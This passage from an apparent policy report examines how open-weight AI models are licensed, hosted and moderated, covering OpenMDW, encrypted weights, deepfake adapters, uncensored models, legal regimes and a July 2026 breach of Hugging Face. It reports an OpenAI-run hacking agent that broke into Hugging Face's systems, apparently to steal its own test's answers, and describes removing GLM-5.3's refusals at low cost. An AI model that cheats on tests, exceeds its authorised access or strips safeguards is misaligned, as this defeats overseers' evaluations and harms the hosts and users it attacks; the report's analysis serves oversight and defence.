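| Dataset to GitHub project | 204,307 | 50,977 | 25.0% |

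In 84.9% of the licence conflicts between models and projects, the model had an AI-specific licence, which often limits use, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project with the same kind of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends on a rule that software using such a model must include the model's licence terms, so it should not be read as the share of projects that broke the law. Many projects contain only the model's name and download it from Hugging Face when someone runs them. A permissive licence on that kind of project covers the project's own code, and the user still has to get through any gate on the hub. When Jewitt and colleagues checked the same steps against other compatibility tables, the rate was 3.2% with one from the European Commission and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Without the dominant pattern,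 the 35.5% would fall to about 5.3%.

The study does establish that the limits become hard to see. Someone who installs a project marked "MIT" has little reason to suspect that the licence of the model inside it forbids certain uses. Jewitt and colleagues think most of these licence conflicts are easy to fix, and their prototype tool found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects.

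Derivative models on Hugging Face usually kept the original licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the licence tags of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that they differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. Most of the changes were to less restrictive terms. Derivatives of Gemma that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's licence required anyone sharing a derivative to pass on the original agreement.

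Some of these changes may be legitimate. Nvidia's October 2025 licence, for example, lets people put their own terms on a derivative if they otherwise comply with Nvidia's. But the derivative can then appear unrestricted on the hub while its maker is still bound by the original conditions.

### The move to permissive terms

Some developers, including Nvidia, have stopped writing limits on use into their licences. Nvidia's open model licence from April 2025, a copy of which is on Wind River's site, ended the rights of any user who bypassed a guardrail. The October version let users replace a guardrail with a similar one and required them to follow the company's ethics terms. Nvidia's *Open Model Agreement* (2026), released in April, has no guardrail or ethics clause, and its permission is irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright.

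On 28 May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and announced that Nvidia would use it for future releases in four of its model families, including the Nemotron language models. Unlike older software licences, which were written for code, OpenMDW covers everything in a release, including weights, data and documentation. It places no conditions on what the model produces. Recipients must keep the licence and notices when they share the model, and they lose their rights if they file a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright.

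In August, *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) asked the Open Source Initiative, on the Linux Foundation's behalf, to approve the licence. The initiative is the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against "fields of endeavor". A licence that bans surveillance or weapons work can't meet that definition, however reasonable the ban, so a developer who wants the official open-source label has to give up limits on use.

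Few models use OpenMDW, but some come from large companies. Dolan listed 19 Nvidia models under OpenMDW-1.1, and ByteDance had used the earlier version for its Seed-X translation models. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers at the end of August. That is very few for a hub with about 3 million models, but permissive terms were already the norm. In the April 2025 data from Jewitt and colleagues, 62.8% of the models with licence information had permissive licences and 19.0% had AI-specific ones.

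Dropping the guardrail clause probably changed little for people determined to remove a guardrail, since the clause never stopped them. But if someone publishes an uncensored version of a Nemotron model released under OpenMDW, Nvidia can no longer object that they broke the licence, provided they kept the notices. The shift also weakens the limits in other companies' licences, because a business that dislikes Meta's terms now has a wider choice of capable models without such limits.

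### Encrypted weights and keys with conditions

A developer who wants a limit to stay with the files could encrypt them. CryptoTensors, an extension of safetensors by Zhu and colleagues, encrypts each array of weights with its own random key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The file's header stays readable, so a hub can still list the arrays and their shapes. A signature reveals any tampering with the header.

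The header also contains rules for who may load the model. The loader first verifies the signature and checks the rules for the user's machine, which might include requiring a particular device. It then sends the header and some measurements of the machine to a key server, which applies its own rules before releasing the master key. The loader uses that key to decrypt each array when the program needs it.

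Someone who copies an encrypted model file without permission gets only scrambled numbers. Unlike a gate or licence file, encryption makes a new copy useless to anyone the key server refuses, so the model can sit on a public hub.

Speed is a modest obstacle to encrypting model files. The encrypted 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 108 seconds to load in Transformers, compared with 21 seconds unencrypted. In a profile of the loader, most of the extra time went on moving data in memory rather than on decryption. Once loaded, the model ran about as fast as the unencrypted version. The encrypted file was only 178 kilobytes larger.

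An approved user who wants to break the rules is harder to stop. Their machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the prototype keeps the decrypted arrays in memory, where the user could copy them. The user also controls the software that checks the local rules. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but no keys, and they leave the security of the key server out of scope, so they do not claim to solve this problem.

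The key server could release the key only to a machine that proved it was running approved software in a secure enclave, like those in Schnabl and colleagues' audits. The enclave would hide the weights from the machine's owner. This would rule out most home computers, and a flaw in the enclave could expose the weights.

Encryption also defeats much of the purpose of open release. Zhu and colleagues designed the format for companies that want to keep their weights private, but people choose open models partly so they can retrain, quantize and study them, which requires the decrypted weights. Encryption adds little to a gate if the developer gives the key to everyone who asks, and the model is no longer open if only a few people can get it. Users would also depend on the key server, and could be left with files they can't load if the company shut it down.

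The format makes more sense for a model that a developer would otherwise keep private, such as one that can provide detailed information about dangerous viruses. The developer could share it with 20 vetted laboratories through an ordinary hub, and a stolen copy of the file would not expose the weights.

### Licences as grounds for legal action

A licence can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every misuse. It can give a developer the right to sue or to ask a hub to remove a copy, and honest users can read it to learn what the developer considers unacceptable.

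Some licence conditions have clearer legal support than others. Jewitt and colleagues note in their 2026 audit of permissive licences that courts have treated open-source conditions as enforceable under copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that a developer of model-railway software could claim copyright infringement against a company that had ignored his licence's conditions. The case concerned requirements to give credit and note changes in human-written code, not limits on how model weights are used.

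Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled, because an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms. Gated downloads then help prove agreement, because they give the developer the user's account name, email address and the date they accepted. Someone who got the files from a friend may not have agreed to any terms.

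Few cases of enforcement are on record. Developers can make copyright claims against hosts, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak, but the weights kept circulating. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had few practical means of stopping them. No court appears to have ruled against anyone for using an open-weight model for a forbidden purpose.

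The argument for licences is stronger for companies, because a firm with customers, investors and a legal department has a lot to lose from a public breach. Evidence also suggests that firms read the terms. The Linux Foundation revised OpenMDW after feedback from corporate lawyers, and presented it as an option for organisations that wanted to avoid restrictive licences. If companies ignored such restrictions, there would be little demand for a licence without them.

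Licences are therefore most useful against conduct that is legal but unwelcome, such as a business offering a sexual chatbot built on Gemma. They add less against fraud or weapons-making, where criminal penalties are already much more severe than the consequences of a copyright claim. A developer that wants its limits followed could at least require anyone who shares a copy to gate it too, so that each new user has to accept the terms. Meta's Llama licence doesn't require this.

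## Removing models from hubs, and what the law asks of hosts

A licence can give a developer grounds to ask a hub to remove a copy of a model, but many harmful models don't violate any licence. To remove those, a hub relies on its own content policy and, increasingly, on the law. Removal stops new downloads from that hub, but anyone who already has the files can upload them again.

### What Hugging Face forbids

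Hugging Face's content policy bans all sexual material involving minors and any sexual content "created without explicit consent". According to *Announcing our new Community Policy*, the company emphasised consent because the law in this area was still changing. The policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A clause that seems to apply only to Australian users also requires them to take steps, before uploading, to reduce the risk that someone could use their files to generate child abuse or pro-terror material.

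Hugging Face can remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks the version dated April 2025. Clear violations are subject to "immediate action". An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. Copyright claims follow a separate process, in which the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action if the uploader files a valid objection.

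According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, any user can report a repository by picking a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and adding a description. The site then opens a public discussion. This process suits a faulty model or a disputed licence, but it works poorly for a woman who has found a model that makes nude images of her, because the report draws attention to the model and the uploader can read it. In July 2026 Senator Hassan (2026), the ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face to explain by 20 August how a person in that position could notify the company.

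### Measures short of deletion

Hugging Face can also do several things that leave a repository in place:

| Measure | What changes | Who can still get the files |
|---|---|---|
| Warning tag | A pop-up appears before the model's page opens | Anyone, after one click |
| Lower visibility | The model is harder to find on the hub | Anyone who has the address |
| Gate | Users must accept terms or wait for approval | Anyone the owner lets in |
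| Request to make it private | The owner hides the repository | The owner and chosen colleagues |
| Disabling | The hub blocks access | Nobody, from that hub |

Download programs never show the warning tag, just as they never show a scanner's warning. The model's owner decides how strict a gate is, and the owner may be the person who made the model harmful.

Hugging Face went through several of these steps in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan. Staff first switched off the demo on the model's page and the one-click deployment option, which kept people with little technical skill from using the model. They later blocked access altogether. The company had no content policy at the time, so it worked out the rules during the dispute.

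Removal decisions have been inconsistent even where a policy exists. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a Hugging Face co-founder had removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing, partly because the terms forbid impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

### Nudification tools and the pressure on Civitai

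Tools for making sexual images of real people are among the clearest breaches of the policy. Many are adapters that steer a general image model towards one person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes (fake depictions of identifiable people) listed on Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image models. Most were on Civitai. The models had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

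Civitai then banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. A site that sells to individual customers can't easily do without card payments, so a processor's threat to leave may work faster than a victim's complaint. But payment companies' rules can be blunt. Civitai's ban covered likenesses in general, so it presumably removed some harmless models too.

Many of the banned files soon reappeared. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number in *Deepfakes on Demand*. If the two counts are comparable, most of the models did not move to Hugging Face, though they may have moved elsewhere. More than a week after the report, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were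 still up. Hugging Face later removed some of them.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The adapters' filenames showed that they were for an image model used mainly for pornography. Transformer sent Hugging Face the links and had received no reply by publication. It also found that most of the accounts from its 2025 investigation still existed, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files.

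In these cases, the company mostly deleted individual files after journalists pointed them out, and left the accounts open. The policy allows it to close an account, which would do more to stop a user who uploads one adapter after another.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, which are apps that run a model on the company's own servers. People use a Space in a web browser without downloading anything, so shutting it down ends its use immediately. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics examined the most popular Spaces in July and set up its own to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. AI Forensics put the share that targeted a minor at 6.7%. Seven of the nine leading image-editing models it tested complied with such requests, and only 3% of the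 Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation.

The shares describe people who used a few image-editing apps, so they don't measure how common such requests are across the whole hub. The 3% figure is more damaging, because Hugging Face controls the servers that run each Space and could require a filter before an app goes live.

### What uncensored models can do

Uncensored models are a harder problem, because many people have lawful reasons to use them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the hub held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". That is about 0.2% of the 3 million models on the hub, though the count leaves out uncensored models without such tags.

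One takedown suggests where Hugging Face draws the line. In early October, it removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, whose repository name advertised it for offensive hacking. A second uncensored GLM-5.3 from the same account stayed up behind an access gate, and its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another account's version, which also stayed up, was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had removed only the first, and got no answer.

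The capability is real. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published Anthropic's tests of the model. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment twelve days earlier. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the figures side by side:

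| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | Claude Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 (13.7%) |
| Anthropic: full hijack of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview, 6% |
| CAISI: the same exploit benchmark, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score, 100% |
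| CAISI: a second exploit benchmark | 9.4% | Best US score, 44.4% |

The gap in the first row is small enough to be chance. CAISI found a wider gap because it counted differently, and on its combined measure GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best US models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and does not publish their weights. But CAISI, which does not sell models, also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

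GLM-5.3 refuses many harmful requests as released. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. The 100% result came from a copy whose weights they had altered to remove refusals. The same attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the altered copy refused 2% to 12%, down from more than 90%, and it did no worse on science questions. The alteration cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. In discussing the previous version, GLM-5.2, CAISI had warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

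These costs limit what a takedown can achieve. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so a criminal group that can rent enough of it to run the model for long can probably afford to remove the refusals too. Deleting copies that already have the refusals removed mainly affects people who lack the skill to remove them, and people who would have tried the model only because it was easy to download.

### The dispute over hosting them

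Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But he objects to the mass distribution of uncensored models, which he told Stokel-Walker are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He wants a conversation with Hugging Face about what it hosts.

Philipp Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, calls the refusals "censorship" and says removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in that being true, and download counts can't settle it because they don't show why people download a model. Woodward agrees that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games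 technology, doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks, since nobody controls a model after its release.

When Hugging Face's staff analysed the July intrusion into the company's own systems, they first tried leading models through commercial services. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that this did not work, because the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. The company advises other security teams to prepare an open model on their own machines. This is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for uncensored copies, because a model with its refusals intact might have been enough, and because security teams could still download uncensored copies if hubs strictly limited access to them.

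Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard. Such methods would help a security team that needs candid answers about malware but not instructions for making a nerve agent.

It is uncertain whether uncensored models have done much harm so far. By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*. This is weak evidence of safety, because the weights had been available for only a little over a month and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Closed models can also be misused, as in JFrog's ARTEX case, where the hacking agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

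### Judging intent from a file

Hugging Face bans models "designed" for attacks, but a model's weights don't show what its maker intended. An uncensored model that helps a hospital's security team test its network would give the same help to someone trying to break in. Moderators therefore have to judge intent from the model's name, its description and the uploader's other work.

GitHub states in its rules on tools for making abusive images that it judges a project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. Hugging Face seems to have done something similar in October, when it removed a model advertised for offensive hacking and left up a plainer-sounding version from the same account.

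A rule about marketing is easy to evade, since the maker can delete a sentence from the model card and upload the same weights under a blander name. The rule may still reduce harm, because a model whose description can't mention hacking is harder for would-be hackers to find, although they could search for "uncensored" instead.

Testing would give hubs a firmer basis for deciding. A hub could run each suspect model on a fixed set of harmful requests and gate any that complied with most of them, regardless of its model card. But many ordinary models would fail too, including small ones that never had much safety training, and the hub would have to justify restricting them. The test would also measure only a model's willingness to answer, and a weak model that answers everything may be less useful to an attacker than a strong one that often refuses.

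Nudification adapters raise fewer of these doubts. If an adapter reproduces one named woman's face and its filename pairs it with a pornographic model, it has hardly any innocent use. A moderator who reviews the page can usually decide from that alone.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to all hosts with users in the EU since February 2024. A host is not liable for illegal content that a user uploads, provided that it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. EU governments can't oblige it to monitor everything on its site. In return, it has to run a notice-and-action system:

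1. Anyone can send an electronic notice that gives the exact location of the content and explains why it is illegal.
2. The host confirms that it has received the notice, makes a timely decision and tells the sender the result.
3. If the host removes, blocks or demotes the content, it gives the uploader its reasons.
4. All but the smallest platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions and cooperate with certified dispute bodies.

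Hugging Face is too big for the Digital Services Act's small-company exemption, which covers firms with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of no more than €10 million. Its annualized revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026. Its content policy probably mentions dispute bodies because of this law. A public discussion thread would not meet the law's requirements by itself, because the host must confirm receipt of each notice and give reasons for its decision.

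The Act relies on other laws to define what is illegal. No EU law bans uncensored language models as such, so a complaint about one depends on Hugging Face's own policy. The Act still requires hosts to enforce their terms diligently and objectively, so the uploader of the GLM-5.3 version that Hugging Face deleted in October could reasonably ask why similar models stayed up.

Nudification is different because the EU has now banned it in the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification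 apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers can't put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection.

The AI Act treats a model as one component of an "AI system", which also needs parts such as a user interface. A Space where visitors upload a photograph and get back a nude image is a system, and whoever published it is probably the provider. An adapter file with no interface is probably not a system, though somebody who builds an app around it would be covered. Releasing a system as free and open-source software doesn't exempt the provider, because the Act's exemption for such software doesn't cover prohibited practices.

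Hugging Face itself is a less obvious target, because the AI Act leaves in place the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts. The company should keep that protection if it acts on notices, but could lose it by becoming too involved. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), the EU's highest court held that a marketplace can't rely on the exemption if it plays an active role, for example by promoting sellers' offers. AI Forensics makes a similar accusation against Hugging Face, because the platform also helps users compare and optimise the tools.

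The Commission may settle some of these questions in its guidelines on the ban. The guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At Hugging Face's June revenue, 7% would be about $7 million, so the €35 million maximum would apply. The maximum would be much higher if regulators counted Nvidia's turnover after the purchase.

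### Britain, the United States and China

Britain has a narrower offence aimed at the models themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, made it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The definition includes information in electronic form, so it can cover an adapter or a set of weights. A general image model that a criminal misuses should fall outside it, because nobody made or adapted the model for that purpose. The government later proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce such images, since a safety researcher who generated one would otherwise risk prosecution.

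Britain used the same bill to ban nudification tools. Transformer reported in June 2026 that legislation against distributing such tools had passed but was not yet in force. Once it is, a British user who uploads a nudification adapter will commit a crime even if nobody runs it. This goes further than the EU's ban, which applies to systems.

In the US, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that host user content to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The request process became compulsory in May 2026. The Act doesn't mention the models that make such images, so a victim can get a picture deleted while the adapter that produced it stays online. Some states have their own laws on creating the images.

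On 16 October 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt and that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules include this exemption, Hugging Face could keep hosting the Qwen, Kimi and GLM models it already has. A future model might need a licence before its developer could upload it abroad, which would move part of the control from the hub to the Chinese government. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

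### Recognising a model that comes back

None of these laws keeps a deleted model off a hub unless the hub can recognise it when somebody uploads it again. The easiest method is to check the hash of every new upload against a list of hashes of removed files. This takes almost no extra work, because the hub already computes a hash for each file, and it never flags a different file by mistake. KIberblick found a malicious GGUF file in Ollama's library this way.

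A list of hashes misses edited copies, so a hub could also compare smaller pieces of each file. Hugging Face's storage system already cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and keeps only one copy of each distinct chunk. If someone uploads a removed GGUF model with a different chat template, nearly all the chunks of weights will still match. This method would miss a quantized copy, because quantization changes the numbers in almost every chunk.

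| What the uploader does to the removed model | Hash of the whole file | Hashes of chunks | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames the file | Match | Match | Match |
| Edits the metadata or chat template in a GGUF file | No match | Nearly all match | Match |
| Quantizes the weights | No match | No match | Close match |
| Trains the model a little more | No match | Few or none match | Close match |

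The hub can't solve this by quantizing the removed model itself and adding the results to its list. Liu and Tsai found that the same settings can produce different files on different computers, so the list would miss many copies made with no intent to evade it, let alone deliberate variations.

Comparing the weights as numbers is more robust. A standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For lists a and b it is

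(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. Suppose four weights are 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.44, and a very crude quantization rounds them to 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The top of the formula is 0.288 and the bottom is about 0.2888, so the similarity is 0.997. Every number has changed, and the match is still obvious.

This would take few resources even for a large hub. A sample of a million weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 2 megabytes, and the header of a safetensors or GGUF file shows where to find them. Hugging Face gains roughly 3,700 models a day, so sampling each one would mean reading about 7.4 gigabytes a day, less than half the size of one Kimi K3 weight file.

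The trouble is that similarity catches innocent relatives too. An uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 is almost the same as the official GLM-5.3, so a hub that blocked everything resembling the copy would also block the original and all its lawful derivatives. To avoid this, the hub could subtract the official weights first and compare only the changes. Call the removed copy's changes e and the rounding errors from quantization n. If the errors have nothing to do with the changes, the similarity between the removed copy's changes and those of a quantized re-upload is about

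|e| / √(|e|² + |n|²).

If the rounding errors are ten times as large as the changes, the formula gives 1/√101, or about 0.1. Two unrelated lists of a million numbers would usually score within a few thousandths of zero, so 0.1 would still stand out. The method would work less well in practice, because real rounding errors are less random than the formula assumes and the hub would need to know which official model to subtract.

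A match would identify a kind of alteration rather than a particular upload, because two people who separately remove the refusals from the same model may make similar changes. That is fine if the hub's policy bans the alteration, but Hugging Face's doesn't, and an uploader who had never advertised hacking could object to losing a model because it resembled one advertised for that purpose. Somebody determined to evade the check could also rearrange the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same but make a direct comparison useless.

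Exact matching should work best on nudification adapters. They are small, people have little need to quantize them, and users who move a collection between sites may copy the files unchanged. If the 5,000 adapters from Civitai arrived on Hugging Face unaltered, a list of hashes from Civitai would have been enough to stop them at upload. Companies already share hash lists of known child abuse images. No such list appears to exist for models, so each hub has to find and judge the same files again.

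## Dependence on one hub: breach, ownership and other channels

Hugging Face's rules matter more than any other hub's because most people get their models there. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes it as the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Any check it adopts therefore reaches many users, but a break-in or a change of owner can also affect most users of open models at once.

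### How concentrated downloads are

Nobody seems to publish comparable download counts across hubs. Each site counts in its own way, and files shared by torrent or kept on a company server may not appear in any total. It is still safe to assume that Hugging Face leads outside China, because common programs such as Transformers fetch models from it unless the user chooses another source. The site is not accessible in China, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025). Users there presumably get most of their models from ModelScope or from mirrors, so a warning on Hugging Face's pages would not reach them.

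Concentration within Hugging Face is easier to measure. In March 2026, Hugging Face gave figures for its most popular models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises a later company report, and Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* analyses the 3,000 most-downloaded models.

| Group | Share of downloads | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|
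| 10 most popular models | 24.8%, counting only the top 3,000 models | July 2026 |
| 200 most popular models | 49.6% | March 2026 |
| 1,000 most popular models | 77.9% | October 2025 |
| 50 most popular publishers | 80.2% | October 2025 |
| 1.5% of repositories | 99.2% | August 2026 |

The hub had 2.96 million models in August, so the last row covers about 44,000 repositories. A team of 100 people could check them all within a year at two a day each. A large company could afford that, and it would cover almost every download.

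A control limited to the most downloaded models would not cover the files most likely to cause harm. The most popular models are mostly small and old, and many of them sort or compare text instead of writing it. In the October 2025 figures, models that generate text accounted for 9.5% of downloads among the top 50 publishers. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded that year, and that models with more than 70 billion parameters made up 3% of the year's downloads. A rule about dangerous capabilities would therefore have to target a small group of large models, regardless of downloads. Malware is also usually found in models with few downloads. The five poisoned GGUF models, for example, had fewer than 3,000 downloads between them.

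Old models also make it hard to introduce new requirements. Sixteen of the top 50 publishers were individuals, and ten of those had released nothing new in 2025. If Hugging Face required every publisher to sign their files or add a safety test, many of these people would probably never respond. The hub would then have to exempt their models or block files that thousands of working programs fetch every day.

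### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent carried out an entire intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, which lasted about two and a half days. The company first described it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agent used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets on the company's servers. It then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had been testing its models for hacking ability and that the agent was running on them.

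Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on 27 July. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat. The agent had apparently guessed that Hugging Face stored the solutions to the agent's test and set out to steal them. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July, including the early ones on other companies' systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

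The post-mortem showed a wider intrusion than the first account, as Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains:

| What the intruder might have reached | Hugging Face on 16 July | Hugging Face after the post-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Still under investigation | Five datasets, apparently related to the test, and records of dataset searches |
| Internal systems | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Also an internal database, production systems, a secret with 136 keys and a few source-code repositories |
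| Public models | No evidence of tampering | No other models, datasets or Spaces affected |
| Hugging Face's own software | Verified clean | No unauthorised change in anything released |

The intruder also gained write permissions. Hugging Face found no sign of unauthorised changes to its software but could not claim that the intruder had been unable to make them, so Dubach rightly distinguishes between having write access and using it. The source code matters even more than the models here, because a malicious change to a library that millions of people install could have reached users of every model on the hub, and safetensors would not have protected them.

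This intruder also had no interest in altering models. According to Forlini, a Hugging Face employee noted that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud provider, it asked only for a simulation. An intruder who wanted to spread malware could have used the same access very differently.

Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It tightened the rules on what can run in its systems, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. These repairs are sensible, but they don't let people outside the company confirm that the models are unchanged.

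### Checking the hub from outside

Hugging Face's finding about public models rests mainly on its own records and on the outside specialists it hired. A user who downloaded a model before 11 July, when the agent entered the company's systems, can independently check part of the finding by comparing the hash of each old file with that of a fresh download. If the hashes match, nobody altered the file in between. If they differ, the repository's history should show a new version from the publisher, and the user can ask the publisher about any change missing from the history.

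An intruder who replaced the weights of a popular model, such as one of the widely used Qwen models, would run a high risk of discovery because thousands of people have old copies. But about half the models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads in total, and for many of these the only other copy may be on the publisher's computer.

A public list of hashes would help with the less popular models. A commit hash on Hugging Face is 20 bytes long, so the latest hashes for all 3 million models would take about 60 megabytes. If an outside organisation saved that list every day, an intruder could not rewrite a model's history without being noticed. Someone checking a download would still have to hash the weights, because an intruder might alter the stored file without changing the record of its hash.

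The list would show that a repository had changed, but not who had changed it. A publisher's signature can show whether the change came from the publisher, even if an intruder controls the hub, as long as the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere. A user could then check a new download without having an old copy or trusting the hub's account of the break-in.

The intruder could still delete the signature, and the model would then look like the millions that were never signed. Users would notice only if they already knew that the publisher signs every release. Automatic signing by the hub, which Kaggle has tried, gives less protection here because someone who controls the hub's account system may be able to obtain valid signatures.

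### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September, less than two months after the intrusion, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the site would remain open to the whole industry and would support open-weight models "from every model builder". He said developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use it, and that it would keep working with other companies' chips and cloud services. He also offered Nvidia's help with safety and model evaluation, without giving details. According to Huang, Hugging Face's chief executive had approached him about the company's future.

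The US Justice Department is examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals (cited in Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed that there was an inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

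The questions are part of a broader investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that the investigation also covers Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. That purchase raised similar worries about access, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep the software open. An investigation doesn't imply that a company has broken the law, and it may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027. Neither the department nor the companies appear to have announced an outcome by early December, so Hugging Face is still independent.

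### Safety rules from an owner with competitors

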